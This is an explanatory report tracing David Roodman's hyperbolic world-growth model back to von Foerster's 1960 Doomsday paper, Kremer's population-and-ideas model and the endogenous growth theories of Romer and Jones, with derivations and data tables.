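# The intellectual lineage of David Roodman's growth model: von Foerster, Kremer and endogenous growth theory

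## The 1960 Doomsday paper and the equation Roodman inherited

David Roodman's growth model is a statistical description of the world economy over the last 12,000 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits one equation to estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, dated the paper June 2020 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. He found that world output has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. The model's equation comes from a 1960 paper on world population. Its feedback loop, in which a larger population finds more ideas and can then grow further because of them, comes from the economist Michael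 Kremer. Its theory of how ideas differ from the other things an economy uses comes from Paul Romer and Charles Jones.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant. A population that grows continuously at 1% a year doubles about every 69 years, whether it has a thousand members or a billion. If y is its size and s its growth rate, then dy/dt = s × y.

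In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size. Roodman writes the equation as

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s × y^B. The exponent B, called the scale effect, determines how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, a population twice as large has twice the growth rate. If B is 0.5, the population has to quadruple before its growth rate doubles.

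The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow y^(−B) instead of y. By the chain rule, y^(−B) changes at the rate −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt, and substituting the equation for dy/dt reduces this to −s × B, which is a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its starting value y0^(−B), and

y = (y0^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

Because y^(−B) falls in a straight line, it eventually reaches zero, and y becomes infinite. This finite-time singularity occurs at time 1/(s × B × y0^B).

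This example uses B = 1, a starting size of 1 and a starting growth rate of 1% a year. It compares the result with an exponential that starts at the same size and growth rate.

| Years elapsed | Hyperbolic size (B = 1) | Exponential size (B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 75 | 4 | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 2.40 |
| 100 | infinite | 2.72 |

Each hyperbolic doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. With a smaller B, the doubling times shrink more slowly (with B = 0.5, each is about 71% as long as the last). Their sum is still finite for any B above 0, so the equation implies a date when the growing quantity becomes infinite.

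However, growth can accelerate without leading to a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, sets out the general condition. The time a quantity needs to grow by a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed of growth at that point. There is a singularity if these times, added up over all sizes, come to a finite total. For the equation dy/dt = y × log(y), the total is infinite, so y is finite on every date even though its growth eventually outruns every exponential. Evidence for a singularity therefore has to show that the growth rate rises steeply enough with size, as it does when it follows a positive power of size, and not only that growth has sped up.

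### People as a coalition against nature

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied the hyperbolic equation to human history in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist, and all three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

Von Foerster and his coauthors began with an imaginary population living in what they called paradise, with unlimited food, no hazards and no harmful contact between its members. Each member has a fixed fertility and mortality. The difference, which they called productivity, is the population's growth rate, so the population grows exponentially.

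When resources are limited, biologists usually assume that crowding lowers productivity. In the simplest version, productivity falls linearly as the population grows, and the population follows an S-shaped logistic curve up to a ceiling. The curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well, but it had fit human populations poorly. As *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others had predicted one ceiling after another for humanity, and world population passed each of them.

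Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot explained the difference with game theory. Organisms that communicate poorly compete with each other, and one's gain is mostly another's loss, but those that communicate well can form coalitions, until the whole population is effectively a single player with nature as its opponent. A bigger coalition may be better at removing hazards and improving living conditions, so growth per head may rise with population. They pointed to cities and mass communication as signs that humanity was such a population, and "tentatively" made productivity proportional to a power of population, N^(1/k). This is the hyperbolic equation, with B equal to 1/k.

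Roodman points out that exponential growth requires no contact between people, since two isolated populations that each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% combined. But in this equation, if B is 1, joining two equal populations doubles the growth rate of both. The equation makes sense only if people affect each other and, on balance, help each other.

### The fit and its date

To test the idea, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They discarded figures that seemed merely to repeat one another. A least-squares fit, which minimises the squared gaps between curve and data, gave

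N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (years left)^0.99

where "years left" counts down to the singularity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7%. The first number in the formula is the population it implies one year before the end, 179 billion.

Their exponent k was 0.990, with a margin of 0.009, which makes B about 1.01. The growth rate of world population had therefore been almost exactly proportional to world population. This effect is much stronger than they had assumed when they introduced productivity as a "weak" function of numbers. In a classroom exercise for the Mathematical Association of America, Smith and Moore have students refit the data and then ask whether the power is small, as the coalition model supposed, and the fit shows that it is not.

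The equation's date of 2026.87 is consistent with the famous 13 November 2026, which is the 317th day of the year, since 317/365 rounds to 0.87. Any day from the 12th to the 16th would also fit. The 13th is a Friday and von Foerster's birthday, which is why Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke.

The printed paper mistakenly gives the doubling time as 0.445 times the years left. Its formula, 1 − 2^(−1/k), gives about 0.50, as expected with B so close to 1. The error does not affect the doomsday date.

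The margin of 5.5 years is less reliable than the curve. Roodman finds it unclear how anyone did such a fit in the age of the slide rule. He thinks the authors most likely chose the date somewhat informally, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms. That would matter, because the date and the exponent are hard to estimate separately. Yakovenko cites *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, in which Johansen and Sornette used population data up to 2000. When they assumed a singularity in 2030, 2040 or 2050, the best exponent was 0.88, 1.01 or 1.14 respectively. Their preferred critical date was 2052, give or take ten years.

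Researchers also disagree about how far back the curve holds. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a simple hyperbola accounts for 99.91% of the variation in world population between the years 1 and 1973. Yakovenko plots the inverse of population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line, and finds a kink at about 1700. Population grew along one curve until then and along another, roughly four times as steep, from then until 2000. The two results are compatible because most of the variation in absolute numbers comes from the last few centuries, so a fit can account for nearly all of it and still miss a change of pace around 1700. Yakovenko's singularity for the later period falls in 2030, close to the date predicted in the 1960 paper.

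Von Foerster and colleagues also checked the formula themselves, by a looser method. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backwards, which gives 200,000 people a million years ago and puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

### A joke with a policy attached

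The paper dates the end of the world to a Friday the 13th, but von Foerster may not have meant this literally. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that autumn that he did not really expect infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth must bring. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his technical paper, Roodman (2020) also takes the date as tongue in cheek.

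The paper only partly supports this. Its subtitle makes infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. But the authors also concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. They used this to argue, against pessimists who expected famine, that food would not run out and that their great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death."

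The paper ends by arguing for birth control. Since people now shaped their own environment, they need not wait for hunger or disease to limit their numbers. They could hold population at a chosen level with a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat". That meant cutting the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family. The paper listed legislation and heavy taxes on larger families among the suggestions others had made, and added that space travel would also work if the travellers were refused permission to return. The policy proposal was serious, although the day of the week given for doomsday was a joke. Roodman uses the hypothesis that a larger population speeds up growth, which does not depend on either.

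*Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), an exchange between six correspondents and the 1960 paper's three authors, ran to eleven pages of *Science* on 24 March 1961. The demographer Ansley Coale sent another letter that year. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, Coale wrote that most demographers had taken the whole paper for a joke and that the theory could not withstand scrutiny. The authors also answered Coale, and in April 1962 they published a further piece in *Science*, which Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers commonly use "projection" for working out what follows from stated assumptions and "forecast" for saying what will happen, and the Doomsday paper contained some of both.

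The two sides disagreed about what drives population. Demographers worked from fertility and mortality, to which the Illinois group added people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) sums up the objections as the exotic prediction, the lack of a supporting model and a "suspicious simplicity". The objection about the missing model has held up best.

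Some readers took the date at face value. The New Zealand physicist Keay broadly accepted the forecast in a 1961 newspaper article, *Future Of The Human Race*, but noticed that the theory leaves out the fifteen to twenty years between a person's birth and their first child. Keay thought this would delay doomsday slightly, but biology rules out the singularity altogether. In the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left before the singularity, so it passes 25% when about four years remain. If women of childbearing age are a quarter of the population, growth that fast would require every one of them to have a child every year, with nobody dying.

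By 1966 the date was circulating without the equation. The Press's *Doomsday* (1966) carried a wire report in which the scientist Robert White-Stevens predicted "standing room only" for 13 November 2026, with 50 billion people "if present trends are maintained". That figure matches neither the equation, which gives an infinite population on that day, nor constant growth at the 1960s rate of about 2% a year, which would have given around 12 billion.

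### The forecast against the counts

For 1960, the formula gives about 2.8 billion people, slightly below the United Nations estimate of about 3 billion. For 2000, it gives 6.9 billion, somewhat above the estimate of just over 6 billion. For 2020, it gives 27 billion, more than three times the estimate of just under 8 billion.

Population counts published over the years show when the trend turned. The 1966 wire report gave the current population. The demographer Keyfitz wrote *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977) as the total was passing 4 billion. Later figures come from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) and Dahl's *Population Equation* (2005).

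| Date | Formula (billions) | Count (billions) | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1966 | 3.1 | 3.4 | The Press |
| March 1977 | 3.7 | 4.0 | Keyfitz |
| July 1997 | 6.3 | 5.8 | Discover |
| September 2005 | 8.7 | 6.5 | Dahl |
| Mid-2023 | 54 | 8.1 | Yakovenko |

For more than thirty years, the joke forecast was too low. In 1975, when the world had several hundred million more people than the formula predicted, James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target. Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up there in 1987, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway between the 1960 paper's publication and its doomsday date.

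These checks compared population size, which is slow to reflect a change in the growth rate, and the rate had turned long before. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) plots the rate against population. It rises in a straight line, as B = 1 implies, until it reaches 2.1% a year at about 3 billion people, and then it falls. Roodman dates the peak to 1968 and notes that the rate has since halved. The formula gives 1.7% for 1968, so the world was then growing faster than the doomsday curve. For 1980 it gives 2.1% and rising, but actual growth had been slowing for a decade. It gives 3.7% for 2000 and 14% for 2020. The growth rate therefore fell below the equation's prediction before the total did. This explains why *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* can say that demographers marginalized the equation once the data began to diverge in the late 1970s, some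 years before Umpleby found population ahead of schedule.

Friday 13 November 2026 has now passed. World population was 8.06 billion in 2023, according to the World Bank series that Yakovenko uses, and growth of just under 1% a year since then would put it near 8.3 billion by that date. The formula gives 8.06 billion for 2004, nineteen years before the world reached that figure.

It is less clear what the failure implies about the earlier fit. Johansen and Sornette interpret the slowdown as the start of a transition to a new regime, which a singularity in the equation had signalled in advance. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by decline. That peak already looks too low, since growth at the recent pace would have taken the world population past it by 2026. Both proposals describe the slowdown after it happened, and neither could have been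 derived from the 1960 equation, in which a larger population always grows faster.

The equation left out the reason growth slowed, which is that people chose to have fewer children as they became richer. Von Foerster and colleagues remarked that productivity reflects the standard of living "in a sense", and they wrote of a principle of "adequate technology" by which people had always managed to feed themselves. But their mathematics does not include income, technology or land. They estimated B from the data, and the coalition argument does not explain why it should be 1 rather than 0.1 or 3. The paper did not give an economic account of the acceleration, which would explain how a larger population produces more technology, how technology raises output, and under what conditions the extra output leads to a larger population.

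## Kremer's loop between population and ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave von Foerster's Doomsday equation an economic explanation. It assumes that technology limits how many people the world can support and that more people produce more technology. Both ideas were old, but Kremer combined them in a way that yields the equation exactly. He then tested the result on a million years of population estimates and on peoples whom rising seas had isolated from one another.

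### Malthus, Boserup and the number of inventors

The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, writing in 1798. In a Malthusian economy, people who are better off have more surviving children. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, follow an improvement in technology through such an economy. Income rises at first, but the population then grows on the same land until income per person falls back to where it started. An epidemic such as the Black Death leaves the survivors with more land each and higher incomes until the population recovers.

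Ashraf and Galor tested whether better technology led to denser populations rather than higher incomes, using data for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the date when a region took up farming as a proxy for its later technology. Places with better technology or more productive land had denser populations in all three years. The effects on income per person were about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results support the half of the loop that Kremer assumed without testing.

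The second assumption has two versions. Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, and later Julian Simon argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Everyone can use a discovery, whoever makes it, so the total number of inventors matters, not their share of the population. Boserup (1965), writing about farming communities, argued instead that population growth strains the food supply, and that this need makes people change their methods. Kremer preferred the first version. If hardship drove invention, rising incomes should have weakened the effort to invent, but over most of history incomes and the pace of technological change rose together.

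Ronald Lee combined Malthus and Boserup in a mathematical model in 1988. In Lee's model, population grows faster when output per person is higher, and technology grows faster when population is larger. Growth therefore accelerates, but Roodman points out that it never reaches a singularity. Lee made the growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so each doubling of population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology. The solutions are double exponentials, in which the logarithm of population grows exponentially, as in the equation dy/dt = y × log(y). Kremer kept Lee's design but changed the form of the equations, which made a singularity possible again.

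### Deriving the Doomsday equation

Kremer's simple model begins with output Y, which depends on technology A and population P:

Y = A × P^α

Land does not appear in the equation because it is fixed. The exponent α is less than 1, so doubling the population less than doubles output. Kremer took α to be about two-thirds, which makes land's share of output about one-third. Output per person is A × P^(α−1), so it rises with technology (A) and falls as more people (P) share the same land.

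Next comes the Malthusian assumption. Population grows when income per person is above a certain stable level, ȳ, and shrinks when income is below it. In the simple model this adjustment is instantaneous, so income per person always equals ȳ. Setting A × P^(α−1) equal to ȳ and solving for P gives

P = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Population is therefore proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people.

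The equation for ideas follows Kuznets and Simon. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and inventions raise technology by a percentage of its existing level. If g is research productivity per person, the growth rate of technology is

(dA/dt) / A = g × P

To close the loop, take the logarithm of the population equation and differentiate it. The growth rate of population is then 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology, and substituting g × P for the latter gives

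(dP/dt) / P = g × P / (1−α)

This is von Foerster's equation with B = 1 and s = g/(1−α). The coalition argument of 1960 left the value of B open, but Kremer's assumptions fix it. B would change if either proportionality in the equation for ideas failed. Kremer also worked through a more general equation, by Charles Jones, that allows other values.

The population P has to include everyone whose inventions can spread to everyone else, even slowly. So the model does not imply that populous countries are richer or more inventive than small ones. Kremer's example was Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use the inventions of at least as many people.

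China and India raise a harder problem, since both had huge populations but produced little research in Kremer's time. Perhaps crowding makes people poor, and poor people invent less. Kremer calculated how strong this effect would have to be for a larger population to invent less in total. With α at two-thirds and technology held constant, doubling the population lowers income per person by about 21%. Total invention falls only if that loss of income cuts each person's chance of inventing something by more than half, so the chance must rise faster than the cube of income. Even then, the long-run prediction holds, because in the simple model population grows as a result of better technology, and income per person and each person's chance of inventing something stay the same.

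### A million years of growth rates

Kremer assembled world population estimates from one million BC, when he put the population at 125,000, to 1990. He began with *Homo erectus* because it made tools. He then fitted a single straight line relating the population growth rate over each of 37 intervals to the population at the start of that interval. His model implies that this line slopes upwards and passes through the origin. If technology advanced independently of population, the line would instead be flat and above zero.

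The fitted line had a slope of 0.524, so each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth 0.524 percentage points higher. Its intercept was indistinguishable from zero. Because the intervals range from ten to 700,000 years, Kremer also ran the regression with more weight on the longer ones. He repeated the unweighted version on population estimates by Edward Deevey, Colin Clark and John Durand.

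| Population estimates | Intervals | Percentage points of growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Main series, unweighted | 37 | 0.524 |
| Main series, weighted | 37 | 0.504 |
| Main series after 200 BC, weighted | 27 | 0.548 |
| Deevey | 10 | 0.522 |
| Clark | 18 | 0.497 |
| Durand | 5 | 0.816 |

These checks are not fully independent, since Kremer's main series uses Deevey's figures for the earliest dates. Random errors in the estimates, though, should make the data fit the model less well. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly.

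The following calculation is this report's, not Kremer's. Kremer's series has 3.019 billion people in 1960, and multiplying by the coefficient of 0.504 gives a growth rate of 1.52% a year. When B is 1, the time to the singularity is 1 divided by the current growth rate, or 1/0.0152, which is about 66 years. That puts infinite population near 2026, close to the Doomsday paper's date. Raising or lowering the coefficient by one standard error moves the date to 2021 or 2031.

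The same calculation fails if it starts earlier. Kremer's series has 170 million people in the year 1, and with the same coefficient the population would have become infinite by about 1170. Actual growth over the next sixteen centuries averaged only 0.073% a year, well below the fitted line. Growth did accelerate before the Industrial Revolution, from less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% between then and the year 1, by Kremer's estimates. But a single coefficient does not fit both the ancient and the modern data. Kremer found some sign of this when he ended the sample in 1960 and could detect a break at 1800. He suggested that people may have become more productive at research around then, which would raise g. Yakovenko's kink at about 1700 is also evidence of a break.

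Roodman later objected to how the regression treats random shocks, and other researchers dispute the estimates of ancient populations. Even with perfect data, a single time series for the whole world cannot show the direction of causation. Technology might have sped up for reasons unrelated to population, and made population grow faster as a result. To rule this out, Kremer needed to compare several populations that had developed separately.

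### Regions cut off by rising seas

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. Kremer treated this separation as a natural experiment. If the regions began with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have become more technologically advanced, whereas land area should make no difference if technology advances independently of population.

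In 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact, the regions' levels of technology followed the order of their land areas. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, farming and calendars. Australia came third, with a population of hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians came fourth, lacking even some of the mainland's tools, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea had isolated them. The probability of this order arising by chance is 1 in 24 for the first four regions and 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

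Kremer also predicted population densities. When B is 1, the inverse of population falls by a constant amount each year. Land per person does too, by an amount proportional to the region's area. He assumed that every region started with the world's average density, about 33 square kilometres per person. He chose the value of g/(1−α) that gives the Old World its actual density in 1500, and used it to predict the densities of the other three regions.

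| Region | Land (million km²) | Population c. 1500 | Actual people per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly implies that Australia and Tasmania would have similar densities, although Australia is more than 100 times larger. Neither had enough people for the loop to accelerate. The model clearly fails for the Americas, where the actual density was about six times the prediction. The estimate of 14 million people there is also at the low end of the range, and a higher one would make the error larger. The calculation also needs a value of g/(1−α) more than six times the one from the weighted regression.

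Kremer could shrink the first discrepancy by assuming that the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million and by counting sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The prediction for the Americas then rises to about 0.2. A weakness of the test is that its results depend so much on the starting figures. Predictions for a region close to its singularity are extremely sensitive to them, and the Old World was very close in 1500.

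The ranking is better evidence than the densities, but the regions differed in more than size. Birchenall's *Population and Technology* (2007) notes that Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, and proposes sub-Saharan Africa as a fairer comparison for the Americas. Africa's population was larger and grew faster after farming began, yet the Americas had more large cities. Birchenall also uses genetic diversity to infer that Africa had the largest population before farming, although farming started later there than anywhere else. That inference is less secure, because genetic diversity reflects a population's age as well as its size.

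### Toolkits on islands and elsewhere

Anthropologists have since tested the link on many more societies by counting their tools. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Kline and Boyd compared the fishing gear of ten island groups around the time of early European contact and found simpler gear where populations were small. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues examined 40 farming and herding peoples on several continents. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools for getting food and 39% in the number of their parts, with all three on logarithmic scales. Rainfall and temperature did not explain the pattern.

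But an earlier study by Collard and others had found no such effect among 20 hunter-gatherer groups, whose toolkits varied with climate and the risk of running out of food. Read disputes the link for Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012). Collard and colleagues suggest that population may matter only above some threshold, since many of the farming groups were much larger than any of the hunter-gatherer groups.

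In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues criticise the theory behind this research. The best-known model, by Joseph Henrich, assumes that young people copy the most skilled adult. Most copy badly, but a large group is likely to include someone who becomes more skilled than that adult. In simulations, the advantage of large groups disappears when children learn only from a parent or copy the most common behaviour, and fieldwork suggests that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. An experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) also produced evidence against the theory. Over successive generations of participants, paper planes flew further when each learner could learn from one earlier plane-maker, but not when each could learn from two or four. Seeing more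 designs may have overloaded participants' memory.

Much of this evidence bears only indirectly on Kremer's model. Henrich models the loss of skills through poor copying, whereas Kremer models the chance of inventing something. Kremer's P also includes everyone in contact, so a small group that trades with its neighbours belongs to a much larger population. Kline and Boyd made a similar objection to the studies that found no effect. Collard and colleagues replied that their own headcounts also ignored contact, yet still predicted farmers' toolkits. On balance, the link looks fairly well supported for farming societies and doubtful for hunter-gatherers. Even the favourable studies cannot establish that growth is proportional to population, because they compare toolkits at one time rather than measuring how fast they improved.

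*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008) reports that regional populations before farming often stayed level for thousands of years or rose and fell with the climate. Kremer's coefficient also implies near-stagnation at that stage, so this evidence is less damaging to his model than it first appears. Four million people would grow by 0.002% a year at first and take about 25,000 years to double, a trend that swings in climate could easily hide. Dow and Reed differ from Kremer mainly over what started the bursts of innovation that did occur. They attribute them to changes in climate, which led people to try new foods and then get better at obtaining them.

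### How rising incomes break the loop

In the simple model, income per person never changes, which is clearly wrong for the last two centuries. Kremer's fuller model drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly and makes population growth depend on income. Population growth is zero at the stable income level ȳ, rises with income up to a second level, y*, and falls as income rises further.

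The growth rate of income per person equals the growth rate of technology minus (1−α) times the growth rate of population. Income stays constant only if population grows at g × P / (1−α), the rate in the simple model. When P is small, this rate is tiny, and an income slightly above ȳ is enough to produce it. But as P grows, the required rate rises, and people have enough surviving children to meet it only if they are richer. Income therefore rises slowly with population.

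Eventually the required rate exceeds the fastest rate at which population will grow at any income. With Kremer's coefficient of 0.504, a population of one billion would have to grow by 0.5% a year to keep income constant, and one of four billion by 2%. World population growth has never been much above 2%, so on these figures the limit comes at roughly four billion people. Growth peaked in 1968, when the population was about three and a half billion. Past the limit, technology outpaces population and income rises faster. Once income passes y*, population growth falls. This demographic transition breaks the loop at the step where extra output turns into extra people.

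Kremer drew on several explanations for why richer people have fewer children. When wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time on children, especially as women's earnings rise. Parents also invest more in education, and support between generations changes.

In Kremer's model, population growth eventually slows because people become prosperous, not because of famine or overcrowding. The Doomsday equation has no such turning point. Kremer's slowdown is only partly a prediction, because he published the model 25 years after growth had peaked and took the fall in births at high incomes from existing evidence. The model does explain why incomes had to reach that level. If population growth had always kept up with technology, people would have stayed poor and population would have kept growing hyperbolically.

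In the version where technology's growth rate is g × P, that rate keeps rising as long as population does, even if population growth slows. It becomes constant if population levels off, and rises without limit if population keeps growing even at very high incomes. This assumes that each person adds the same percentage to technology, however much of it already exists.

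## Romer, Jones and the conditions for an explosion

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, had already built a theory of modern growth on the same assumption as Kremer, that each person adds a fixed percentage to technology. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, found that this assumption conflicted with twentieth-century data and proposed a weaker one. Under the weaker assumption, growth can explode, hold steady or fade, depending on which inputs to research grow when output does.

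### Steady growth by assumption

Most later growth theory starts from Robert Solow's 1956 model. In it, capital, labour and technology produce output, and people save a fixed share of output to pay for new machines. Each extra machine adds less output than the last. If capital's exponent is one-third, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26%. But wear and tear rises in proportion to the stock, so replacing old machines and equipping new workers eventually absorb all the saving. After that, output per person grows only if technology improves.

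In Solow's model, technology improves at a constant rate that the model does not explain. If it makes labour 2% more effective every year, output per person eventually grows by 2% a year, whatever share of income people save. Roodman stresses that steady growth is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. Economists call such technology exogenous. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, used "endogenous growth" for theories in which growth is an outcome of the economic system itself.

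### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Romer started from the difference between a design and a skill. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and neither person can work in two places at once. A design costs almost nothing to copy, and any number of factories can use it at the same time, a property called nonrivalry.

His example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory and another 100 workers would double its output without any new design work. Now suppose the firm had also spent 20,000 hours on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive. Twice the inputs of every kind would then produce 200,000 larger drives, with three times the original storage. If X stands for all the rival inputs, such as factories and workers, then

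F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X)

Nonrivalry also creates a problem for markets. If a firm in perfect competition paid for each input, including the design, according to what that input adds to output, the firm would pay out more than it earned. Solow avoided the problem by assuming that technology is free to all and that nobody is paid to produce it. In Romer's model, inventors hold patents, and the monopoly profits pay for research. A patent stops competitors from making the product but not from learning from its design, so each invention makes later researchers more productive.

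Romer assumed that this benefit is exactly proportional, so doubling the stock of designs doubles each researcher's productivity. He acknowledged that this made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model", but defended the assumption by arguing that recent history gave no evidence that research opportunities were running out.

### When growth accelerates, holds steady or fades

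Jones's more general equation for ideas allows other possibilities:

dA/dt = g × P^λ × A^φ

Here P is the number of researchers, or the whole population if everyone has the same chance of inventing something. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work and above 1 if they stimulate each other. The returns parameter φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further discovery. Dividing by A gives technology's growth rate, g × P^λ × A^(φ−1).

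If φ is 1, as Romer assumed, A drops out of the growth rate. Growth is steady if the number of researchers is constant. If that number rises by 1% a year and λ is 1, the growth rate also rises by 1% a year, for example from 2% to 4% in about 70 years. Growth then accelerates without limit, but there is no finite-time singularity as long as the number of researchers grows only exponentially.

If φ is above 1, technology reaches a singularity even with a constant population. Kremer ruled this out using the record of growth in income per person, which rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. With φ above 1, growth should have risen by even more over the next century, to above 3.5%, but it did not.

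Jones argued that φ could not be 1 either. The number of scientists and engineers in research and development in the United States rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to more than 400,000 in 1987. If φ and λ were both 1, productivity growth should have risen about fivefold in the United States. Instead it showed no clear trend there or in Germany, and it fell in France and Japan. Adding the four countries together, to allow for ideas crossing borders, does not change the result.

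Jones also fitted a trend to US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The trend overshot actual income by only about 5%. His data rule out anything like a fivefold rise in average growth between the two periods, but not a doubling, because growth rates vary so much from year to year.

In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, also from 1995, Jones kept most of Romer's model but set φ below 1. A given number of researchers then produces a smaller percentage gain as technology advances. Growth is steady only if P^λ rises as fast as A^(1−φ), so that the two cancel out. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, this requires

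growth rate of technology = λ × n / (1−φ)

With n at 1%, λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls to 1% after 100 years and to 0.5% after 300. This kind of growth is called semi-endogenous because people produce it through research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Subsidising research makes people permanently richer but raises the growth rate only temporarily.

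In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how quickly research productivity, the percentage growth produced by each researcher, has fallen. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to a passage Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*, research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. Roodman notes that Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy corresponds to a φ of −2.1. At that value, research productivity halves each time technology improves by about 25%.

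### Closing the loop

Jones's formula takes population growth as given. In a Malthusian economy, population depends on technology, and this can more than make up for diminishing returns to research. In Kremer's model, population is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), where α is labour's exponent in production. Substituting this for P in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + λ/(1−α))

This is the hyperbolic equation again. It leads to a singularity if

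φ + λ/(1−α) > 1

The first term is technology's direct effect on research, and the second is its effect through the number of people. If α is two-thirds and λ is 1, the second term is 3, so growth explodes for any φ above −2. Growth can keep accelerating even as ideas become much harder to find, because each advance supports many more people to look for them.

The table compares the two cases, with λ at 1 and α at two-thirds. Its last column gives the scale effect, B, for population.

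| φ | Technology growth if population grows 1% a year from outside | B if population follows technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises without limit | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.5% | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.33% | 0 |
| −2.1 | 0.32% | −0.03 |

The estimate of −2.1 is just below the threshold of −2 for an explosion. But it comes from the United States between 1930 and 2015, which was not a Malthusian economy, and the threshold is very sensitive to land's share of output. Kremer considered one-third a generous figure for that share. If the share is 0.1 and capital grows along with output, the threshold drops from −2 to −9.

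Population history alone cannot determine φ and λ separately. With φ at 4 and λ at 0, technology would accelerate regardless of population, and population would still follow the Doomsday equation. Kremer rejected that combination because technology had doubled since the Second World War, which should have made it grow eight times as fast.

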